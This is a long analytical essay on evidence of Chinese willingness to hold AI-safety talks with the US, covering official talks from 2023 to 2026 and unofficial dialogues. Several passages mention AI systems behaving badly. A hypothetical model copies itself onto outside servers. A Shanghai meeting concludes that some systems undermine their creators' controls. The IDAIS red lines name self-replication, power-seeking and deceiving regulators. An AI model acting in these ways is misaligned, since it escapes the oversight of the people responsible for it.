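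An official ban on contact is very good evidence of the government's attitude, but poor evidence of whether the people it covers would talk. If anything, it suggests that some of them wanted to, since governments seldom ban meetings that nobody would attend. Even the government may be willing to discuss safety, because the ban may have another purpose, such as stopping rivals from poaching staff or stealing secrets, and officials might make an exception for safety.

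Repeated absence from events with open invitations is weaker evidence of refusal. People stay away because of visas, cost or language, or because the organisers turned them away. In 2013 NASA rejected Chinese astronomers who wanted to attend a conference on planets around other stars at its research centre in California, because officials had read too much into a law limiting the agency's dealings with China. Anyone who looked only at the list of participants might have concluded that Chinese astronomers weren't interested. NASA later reversed the decision.

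Hostile commentary is even weaker evidence of refusal, because what politicians say in public often differs from what they do in private. On 14 September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry made its "fear-mongering" remark the same day. Within ten days the two governments had held what China's ambassador called their first AI dialogue, although officials had met on AI in Geneva in 2024. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted the contrast with Trump's public position.

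Commentary may also be about a policy rather than about whether to hold talks. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes Chinese AI experts who opposed a slowdown but favoured safety measures and global cooperation.

Silence is the weakest evidence of refusal, as the Future of Life Institute's surveys show. In April 2026 the institute emailed the same 35 questions about safety practices to nine AI companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu answered, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This doesn't show that Alibaba and DeepSeek are unwilling to talk, because companies that ignore one survey may answer the next. In the July 2025 round, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu answered, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not (Future of Life Institute, 2025). *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*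 (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight companies were taking part by December. DeepSeek didn't answer in either round, which is slightly stronger evidence, but a company may ignore questionnaires for years because nobody there has the job of answering them.

### Courtesy and substance

Evidence of willingness can mislead as well. Each kind of evidence for refusal has a rough counterpart, and each counterpart has a less flattering explanation:

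| Sign of willingness, from strong to weak | What it might be instead |
|---|---|
| A lab accepts a specific offer and comes to the meeting | Good manners, or a chance to learn what a rival is doing |
| A government returns to talks after a quarrel | A bargaining move in a dispute about trade |
| A government openly permits or funds contact | Permission that no lab wants to use |
| A lab's staff regularly attend open meetings | Recruitment, sales or prestige |
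| Officials speak warmly of cooperation | Diplomatic habit |
| A lab asks for more details | A way to put off saying no |

Three things help to distinguish substance from courtesy, and the easiest to check is who attended. A company can send its government-relations staff to almost any meeting, but sending the person who runs its tests for dangerous abilities takes her away from a model she has to finish. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell 2026) reports that technical staff were in the audience when a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI in October 2026. Their presence is a better sign of OpenAI's interest than a meeting with its public-affairs team would have been.

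Technical staff might come only to learn, though, so what they disclose also matters. Describing a failed safety test in enough detail for the other side to repeat it is more substantive than reading out a published policy as a courtesy, because it is useful to the other side and slightly embarrassing to the speaker.

The last possible sign of refusal is a failure to follow up. Vague promises to stay in touch are worth very little, but anyone can check a promise with a date. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that Ambassador Xie Feng said the next round of official AI discussions would take place in November. A missed date would be evidence of refusal only if innocent explanations could be ruled out. One such explanation is the expertise-authority gap, which Asia Society warns can leave the two leaders with "a channel rather than a process".

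### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each of these things should matter. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain Chinese lab is willing to talk. If nobody has invited the lab, there will be no meeting whether it is willing or not, so the lack of a meeting leaves the estimate at 50%. A sceptic who started at 20% would stay at 20%. Even ten years without a meeting wouldn't change either estimate if nobody had invited the lab during that time.

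Now suppose someone does invite the lab, and it declines. Even willing labs are sometimes busy or nervous, so say that a willing lab declines 40% of the time and an unwilling one 95% of the time. The chance that the lab is willing is then:

(0.50 × 0.40) ÷ (0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

A second refusal lowers it to about 15%, and a third to about 7%. By then most people would reasonably give up, at least on that sort of invitation.

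This only works if the refusals are independent, meaning that each could have gone the other way regardless of the others. If the lab declined all three invitations because of a single travel ban, they count as one refusal and the estimate stays near 30%. If the ban would have stopped a willing lab just as surely as an unwilling one, the refusals are not evidence of unwillingness and the estimate should go back to 50%. Refusals of three invitations from different hosts, months apart and with at least one to meet by video, would be much stronger evidence than three refusals in the same week.

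An acceptance changes the estimated chance that a lab is willing more than a refusal does. On the same numbers, a willing lab accepts 60% of the time and an unwilling one only 5%, so a single acceptance raises the estimate from 50% to about 92%. After three refusals, one acceptance would bring it back to nearly 50%. But this assumes that unwilling labs hardly ever accept. If 30% of them would send someone out of politeness, one acceptance raises the estimate from 50% to only about 67%, so it is worth checking who turned up and what they disclosed.

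### What the public record leaves out

All of this depends on knowing who invited whom, and outsiders often don't. Concordia's visit to OpenAI became public only when Politico reported it in mid-November, about a month later. If no reporter had covered it, someone could have cited October as another month without contact.

Both sides have reasons to keep quiet. A Chinese lab might worry about appearing to give secrets to Americans. An American lab has to consider Congress, where two Republicans have reportedly opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI, as Maxwell notes. Anthropic did not respond when Politico asked it for comment, but that is not evidence that it would refuse to discuss AI safety with Chinese developers.

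Refusals can go unreported, just as meetings can. An American lab that had approached DeepSeek three times without success would have little reason to announce it. Outsiders can't tell whether hidden meetings or hidden refusals are more common, so they can't tell whether the public record makes Chinese developers and officials look more or less willing to talk than they are.

Even a public event can be hard to interpret, as a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September shows. The day before, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, based on a Reuters story with two sources, that DeepSeek would join OpenAI and Anthropic in briefing the council. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), also relying on Reuters, added Moonshot to the list. But Xinhua's report on the meeting named four invited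 speakers: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the American AI company Hugging Face. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) likewise mentions executives from those three companies and none from China.

Neither account explains what happened to DeepSeek and Moonshot. They may have declined, or Beijing may have told them not to speak. They may have had trouble with visas, sat in the room without speaking, or never accepted. The public evidence doesn't justify treating the original report as a Chinese acceptance or what followed as a Chinese withdrawal.

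### A fair test

The obvious way to learn whether Chinese labs would talk is to invite them and publish what happens. A university in a third country, such as Singapore, could send the same invitation, in English and Chinese, to a named senior person at each of seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. The invitation would propose two days of talks on one of Guest and Williams's safer topics, with the option of joining by video. Each invitee would have eight weeks to answer and would get one reminder.

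The list of labs' responses to an invitation needs to include the American labs. If three of the four Chinese labs declined, that would suggest they were unwilling to talk, but if two of the three American labs also declined, the problem would more likely be the invitation.

Besides a plain yes or no, the reply form should let a lab accept on stated conditions, decline with a reason, or say that it would like to come but cannot get permission. The last answer would be especially useful because it would distinguish an unwilling lab from an unwilling government, but a Chinese lab might not dare to give it in writing. The organisers could reduce this problem by promising to publish only the totals for each country, and only after six months. They would lose some detail, but a lab willing to come quietly might well refuse if it expected immediate press coverage.

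The organisers should also publish their plan before sending any invitations, including what they would conclude from each result. Otherwise people will explain away results they don't like. A sceptic could commit in advance to changing their mind if two Chinese labs sent technical staff. An optimist could commit to changing theirs if all four Chinese labs declined two rounds of invitations, with different hosts and topics, while the American labs accepted and nobody could point to an obstacle such as a travel ban.

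The closest thing to this so far is the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute sends companies in both countries the same questions with the same deadline, names those that don't answer, and gives its graders background on Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies by Western habits. But the survey is a questionnaire, not an invitation to talk. Sixteen of its 35 questions are about whistleblowing policies, and the institute publishes the answers in full and has a panel grade the companies. DeepSeek could ignore the survey every year and still be willing to attend a two-day meeting in Singapore.

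## The record of official talks, 2023 to 2026

Official talks are easier to check than invitations between labs, because governments usually announce meetings and publish accounts of them. From 2023 to 2026, China accepted several invitations to talk about AI risk and declined to sign one important statement. For more than two years in the middle of this period, the Chinese and US governments held no official AI talks.

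### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China over the objections of some in his own party, and Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. In it they warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether anyone intended it or not, and promised to keep meeting.

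Signing committed China to very little, since the declaration sets no limits and requires no inspections. But China did attend after receiving a specific invitation with a date and an agenda. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China was not in this group, which Britain described as like-minded, so its absence from the agreement is not evidence that it refused to take part.

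The follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 is the best case for a Chinese refusal. China took no part in the leaders' session on the first day, when ten countries and the European Union agreed a declaration. It did send representatives to the ministers' meeting the next day, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the European Union supported. The ministers had promised to work towards shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon or that could evade human oversight. (Zhipu, unlike its government, did sign a separate set of company commitments.)

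Chinese officials at the meeting had the text of the statement and could presumably have got permission to sign it, but China didn't sign. That looks like a refusal of the statement, but it wasn't a refusal of dialogue, because the officials had come to the meeting. It is hard to tell from outside what they objected to. They may have disliked the thresholds, or joining a process that a group of American allies had shaped the day before.

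At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, nine months after Seoul, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States did not sign, although Vice President JD Vance attended and gave a speech. It makes more sense to read Seoul and Paris as each government rejecting a text it disliked than as proof that either won't discuss AI safety, since both kept attending meetings. In 2024, each also co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that the other had drafted.

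### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

The first official talks on AI between just the United States and China resulted from a summit in California. AFP's *Xi, Biden agree to restart high-level military-to-military talks* (2023), citing Chinese state media, reported that the two presidents had agreed to set up government talks on AI. The delegations met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit.

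The two governments sent different kinds of delegations. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, particularly the export controls on chips.

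Many of the Americans went home dissatisfied. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* cites unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said some of the Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation had too many diplomats and did not seriously discuss the risks of frontier models. This is one side's account, but it fits with who led the Chinese delegation. It leaves out, though, that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the labs, and the ministries responsible for science and industry took part as supporting agencies. Beijing seems to have seen the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, and ministries short of technical staff may have had few experts to send.

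The Chinese delegation raised export controls but did not make them a condition of attending. Geneva therefore counts as an acceptance, although the two sides produced no joint statement or project. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both indicated that they wanted to continue.

The next result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, at the last meeting between Biden and Xi. According to Geopolitechs, the White House announced that the two sides had affirmed the need for "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's account included the same point, so both governments clearly agreed to it.

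*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China, credits the Geneva talks with producing this understanding. The talks may have helped, but Washington had also been asking for it separately. The United States, Britain and France had already made the commitment, and on 2 May 2024, before Geneva, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. In July Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Someone judging China in August would have seen that suspension and an unanswered American request, but by November China had agreed to the request.

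The understanding is still limited. It does not define human control, so giving an officer thirty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation might qualify. It includes no way to verify compliance, and neither country was openly planning to let a machine launch its missiles. According to AI Safety China's summary of his views, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed building on the understanding with detailed risk-assessment procedures and agreed "red lines", but thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

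### Who let the talks lapse

The delegations that met in Geneva never met again. The next official AI talks took place 28 months later, under a different American president.

When Foreign Minister Wang Yi met Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese press release indicated that there would be a second AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). It had not taken place when Biden left office the following January. Either government could have pressed for a date in those five months, but the approaching American election gave both a reason to wait, since Chinese officials could not know whether the next president would want the talks.

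In November 2024, days after the Lima meeting, the United States hosted a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. The reason may have been that the meeting was for a network of such institutes and China had not yet set up its own. China's absence is therefore not evidence that it refused to attend.

Trump's return to office did not restart the dialogue. Geopolitechs describes his administration as cold towards it for most of its first year, and says negotiations on AI focused on chips and computing power. Chinese leaders kept raising the subject. In April 2025 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, that AI brought risks China had not faced before, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. When he met Trump in South Korea that October, Beijing's account listed AI among the areas where the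 two countries could cooperate. At Davos in January 2026 Zhao Hai, a scholar at a state think tank, called directly for reviving the official talks, AI Safety China reports. A month later the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

The public evidence therefore suggests that Washington has been less interested than Beijing in reviving the talks, at least from January 2025. But neither a scholar's appeal at Davos nor a phrase in a summit readout is a government's invitation to meet. If Beijing sent the Trump administration a proposal with a date and got no reply, neither government has made that widely known. Neither government's conduct meets the standard for refusal, but both let the talks lapse.

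The lack of a second round probably also weakened Chinese trust in American commitments. Many Chinese observers doubt that these commitments can survive a change of president or a hostile Congress, and they worry that later politicians could use any Chinese concession as evidence against China.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The American attitude changed in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks that the company limited access to a small group of trusted partners and vetted researchers. On 24 April a US Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, and mentioned AI safety and threats from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs.

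Geopolitechs argues that Mythos was an important reason for the change, and compares its effect to that of the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules for reporting nuclear accidents. The timing fits, and Bessent mentioned Mythos to CNBC just before announcing that the two "A.I. superpowers" would start talking. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, cited the model as an example of how quickly the risks were growing.

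There were probably other reasons besides Mythos. Chinese models were only months behind, so it made little sense for the United States to restrict its own models while Chinese equivalents spread freely. American companies would also be at a disadvantage if Washington made them test models before release and Beijing required nothing similar of Chinese firms. These reasons would have applied without Mythos, but Mythos made them much harder to ignore.

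Beijing was cautious before the summit. When a reporter asked on 7 May about plans for AI talks, the foreign ministry replied that it had no information. On 19 May, after Trump's visit of 13 to 15 May, the ministry's spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

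The White House published a fact sheet on the visit (2026) on 17 May, but according to Geopolitechs it had still not formally announced the AI dialogue when China made its announcement two days later. Trump confirmed only that he and Xi had talked about guardrails. He told Fox News that agreeing on them was "a little hard" while the two countries were competing, but added that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol for best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

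The White House went on to hold the talks after Beijing announced a dialogue and the US president said that guardrails were hard. If Washington had announced the dialogue and Xi had made that remark, many Americans would have wrongly concluded that China was backing out.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18 weeks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two sides were aiming for a date before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. China had not officially confirmed Bessent's timetable, so the delay is weak evidence of reluctance on either side. The number of American agencies that wanted to take part may have slowed the talks down.

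Each country also explained the other's interest in a way that flattered itself. Bessent presented America as the undisputed leader, able to hold the talks from a position of strength. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. Both explanations are consistent with the other side being willing to talk, and governments may find it easier to talk if they can tell their own public they are winning.

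### September: a proposal and an answer

The first AI dialogue of the Trump presidency took place on 20 September 2026 in New York, during trade talks between Bessent and He Lifeng. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry confirmed it four days later. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the ministry specifically called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations. This explains why Chinese officials could call it the "first" even though the two governments had already met in Geneva.

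The ministry's spokesperson described the AI talks in a single sentence that did not name the participants or say what they had discussed, so it is hard to judge whether this meeting had more technical substance than the one in Geneva. The setting suggests some caution, since both countries gave the subject to their trade negotiators in 2026, even though Americans had complained in 2024 that China sent diplomats to discuss frontier AI.

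At these talks the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had made setting it up his priority. Within a week both governments announced that they would create a channel for incidents, a much more concrete result than anything from 2024.

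This exchange is the closest the official record comes to a fair test of Chinese willingness. An American with authority made a fairly specific proposal to a Chinese official of similar rank, on terms that China could meet, and China agreed within days. Beijing's initial silence about the proposal meant very little. The acceptance is strong evidence against the claim that Chinese officials won't discuss AI risks with Americans, though it does not prove that China would report an embarrassing incident.

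The presidents met at the White House on 24 September. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and jointly prevent its misuse. According to the Chinese-language version, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. This is Beijing's paraphrase, and it makes Trump sound much keener than he did in public.

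Each government then published its own list of what the presidents had agreed on. The White House issued its September fact sheet (2026) late on the 25th, and China's list followed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Chinese release |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI dialogue |
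| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Warnings | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Uses "artificial intelligence" and mentions no change of term |

The two texts match on almost everything important, which is reassuring because governments often describe the same meeting very differently. The difference over terminology shows that a White House announcement of what both leaders agreed may not describe what China then does. The difference over the date could matter more. An exchange at any time up to the end of November would satisfy the American wording, and arguably so would a conversation between the presidents. Under the Chinese wording, there would be a "round"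 of the dialogue, which sounds more like another meeting of officials.

Neither text explains what would count as an incident. Berkowitz also points out that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A channel without such rules could still help if a runaway system were attacking networks in both countries, because officials would at least know whom to call. It would help much less in a borderline case, such as an American lab finding that its model had copied itself onto a few outside servers. The lab would want to keep that quiet, and its government could truthfully say that nobody had promised to report it.

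The September agreement is therefore slightly more substantial than the earlier declarations, because anyone can check whether a meeting took place or a channel opened. Most of its value depends on what officials add to it later.

### Xi on human control

Xi has talked for years about keeping AI under human control. The phrase was in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he launched in October 2023, before any official talks with the Americans. He said at the White House that "AI must be kept under human control", and he repeated the phrase in Shenzhen in November.

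Sceptics can fairly call this a slogan. It commits China to nothing, hardly anyone would argue for the opposite, and officials may repeat it because Xi says it. The Chinese word in the September readout, *guankong*, also covers management and regulation, so Xi may have been thinking as much about governments supervising companies as about stopping a machine that doesn't respond to its operators. But he used the phrase before Washington wanted to talk, so he can't have invented it to please Trump. A Chinese official who proposes a meeting with Americans on loss of control can also say that it follows from Xi's own words, which is important protection in China's political system.

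His remarks are therefore reasonable evidence that Beijing permits discussion of the subject, but weak evidence of how much China would give up to make AI safer.

### The terms on each side

Xi also told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". This was presumably a complaint about chip controls. He did not make lifting them a condition of the dialogue, and China agreed to the next round while the controls remained in force.

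Chinese scholars have been more explicit about their terms for cooperation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, in an article that AI Safety China summarises, wants cooperation to be reciprocal, limited to high-risk subjects, and open to developing countries. Her subjects include cyberattacks, loss of control and incident reporting, and many Americans would choose a similar list. But she writes that China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules the United States had defined alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and recommends narrow work, such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on testing.

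These scholars do not speak for the government. If officials held the same view, though, they would be agreeing to talks on fairly mild conditions. An American negotiator could let China help write the agenda while giving up almost nothing.

Agreeing on access to models would be much harder. Some Chinese experts worry that joint testing could be used to gather intelligence on Chinese companies, and Geopolitechs expects Beijing to consider any deep inspection of a model's internal workings unacceptable. China would quite likely refuse that kind of inspection, and so would the United States.

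Others in China ask why the United States should lead the conversation on safety when it has no general federal law on AI. In their view, Washington seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. American participants in unofficial talks reply that state laws and existing consumer protection rules already apply to AI. This reply has some merit, but it does not address the Chinese complaint about who sets the rules.

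The United States also has terms for talks. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The American government has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. China wants the United Nations to have the central role, so the two governments disagree about who should make any rules.

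This disagreement is less of an obstacle to bilateral talks than it might seem. Kratsios ruled out one possible result of dialogue but supported dialogue itself, and China agreed to a bilateral channel even though it prefers the UN. Some Chinese analysts fear that dealing with Washington alone would make it harder for Beijing to present itself as a representative of developing countries. If China later slows the bilateral talks, this concern may be part of the reason, apart from any doubts about safety.

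### November in Shenzhen

The September agreement committed the two countries to another exchange by the end of November, and on 10 November Bessent seemed to expect it. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he told an audience in New York that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He also hoped the two countries could "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". On 17 November, two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes still described the AI talks as due.

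The presidents met as planned, even though the Commerce Department had moved three days earlier, on 16 November, to tighten its chip restrictions, including those on overseas data centres. Beijing could have used this as a reason to cancel, as it had suspended other talks in 2022 and July 2024 over American actions it disliked. It may have held back partly because China was hosting that week's summit of Pacific economies and a quarrel would have embarrassed Xi. But Xi also brought up AI, which he was not obliged to do.

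According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said on 19 November that the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, at the Pacific summit, opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also contrasts Trump's position with Xi's call for cooperation on safety.

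But Trump's rejection of global regulation did not extend to talks with Xi. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two men agreed to establish minimum guardrails. Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed how to define it. Nobody has described the guardrails, so the agreement has no content until someone writes them down.

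The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the two leaders did agree to this, it would extend the 2024 nuclear understanding to conventional weapons, which armies in both countries are equipping with AI.

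There are good reasons for caution about this agreement. Neither government's written statements about the meeting include it, and the Chinese account has nothing on military AI. In 2024, by contrast, both governments put the nuclear understanding in writing. Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. He first said it covered "any military decisions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while the second might allow a swarm of drones to choose hundreds of targets once a general had approved the operation. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

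Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since two presidents can easily agree on such a principle in a few minutes without having it written down. But because the agreement is unwritten and only one side has described it, neither country's officers can hold the other's to it. If China's army deployed a fully autonomous weapon next year, Beijing could say it had never promised not to, and nobody could fairly call the deployment a broken commitment.

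It is unclear whether the promised exchange between officials took place in November. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate round of AI talks. The officials may have met without publicity, the two governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, or they may have missed the date. Since both governments made the promise, a missed date would count against one of them only if the other had offered a day and a delegation and been turned down.

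The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. The two governments could use the meeting to name the people who will staff the incident channel, or to put Bessent's military agreement in a statement that both publish.

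## The record of unofficial dialogues and visits

During the 28 months when the two governments held no official talks on AI, scientists, former officials and a few company employees from both countries kept meeting. Their joint statements describe the dangers of advanced AI in far more detail than anything the two governments have signed. But none of the participants could commit a government to anything, and very few worked for an AI developer.

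### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI labs, supports the series.

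The scientists in the International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) first met on 31 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists among their aims informing talks between governments and preventing the worst outcomes from AI, including human extinction. In their joint statement (IDAIS, 2023), they asked developers and governments to invest more in safety research.

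In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and became much more specific. The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five "red lines". No AI system, they agreed, should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
3. substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
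4. be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
5. be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

They also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size, and a country would get access to global markets only if its rules passed an international audit. Developers would spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

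On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is weak evidence of willingness, because officials are usually polite to distinguished visitors. Their attendance is stronger evidence, as is the fact that Beijing let foreign and Chinese scientists meet in the capital to discuss limits on AI.

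Later meetings covered narrower subjects. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the September 2024 meeting in Venice, asked governments to prepare together for emergencies and to fund research into independent checks of developers' safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants discussed AI systems that deceive people and concluded that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partner in that meeting, and the scientists again met senior officials and technology executives afterwards.

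Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who attended the Shanghai meeting, also met officials separately. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that he met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, and later met a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts of these conversations mention AI safety but not which risks Hinton and the officials discussed.

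The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the meeting's statement in English and Chinese. The signatories predicted that terrorists, criminals and even lone individuals would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They said that leading AI countries, and "the US and China in particular", had a special responsibility to coordinate. In the English text they asked states to "commit to prevention efforts", and in the Chinese text to commit to working together on prevention, which is a slightly stronger call for cooperation.

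They also wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these levels into a legal agreement. They thought delays mattered most for open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once released. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese signatories were supporting a rule that might well restrict Chinese labs more than American ones. This suggests they weren't signing only to please foreign colleagues.

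The statements have had little visible effect on developers. In London the signatories described AI systems that could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. On a literal reading of the Beijing list, developers have probably crossed the fourth line. But the labs carried on, and nobody had agreed who would decide whether a line had been crossed or what would happen next.

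### Two bilateral dialogues

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is older and focuses on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, look back on seven years of it. Edelman says the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. Both sides fear that AI could start a conflict nobody intended, and that criminals or terrorists could use it for hacking or biological attacks.

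Hass describes progress as jagged, with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden improvements. His account of the 2024 government talks in Geneva differs from that of the Americans who complained about the Chinese delegation. He calls the talks "shambolic" and says the two sides had not agreed on an agenda, so each arrived expecting something different. If he is right, poor preparation explains at least part of the disappointment.

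The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms in national security, with American and Chinese definitions side by side. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that the participants published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. The glossary addresses a real source of confusion, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An American who proposes talks on AI safety, meaning loss of control, might get a reply about protecting Chinese networks from foreign attack and mistake the misunderstanding for an evasion. The Geopolitechs author, who has taken part in some unofficial dialogues, was also struck by how differently the two sides understand "AI safety".

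The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, runs a broader dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round took place in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the Americans, and Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led the Chinese. The two delegations agreed on a text, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025), which covers chips, rare earths and wireless networks as well as AI.

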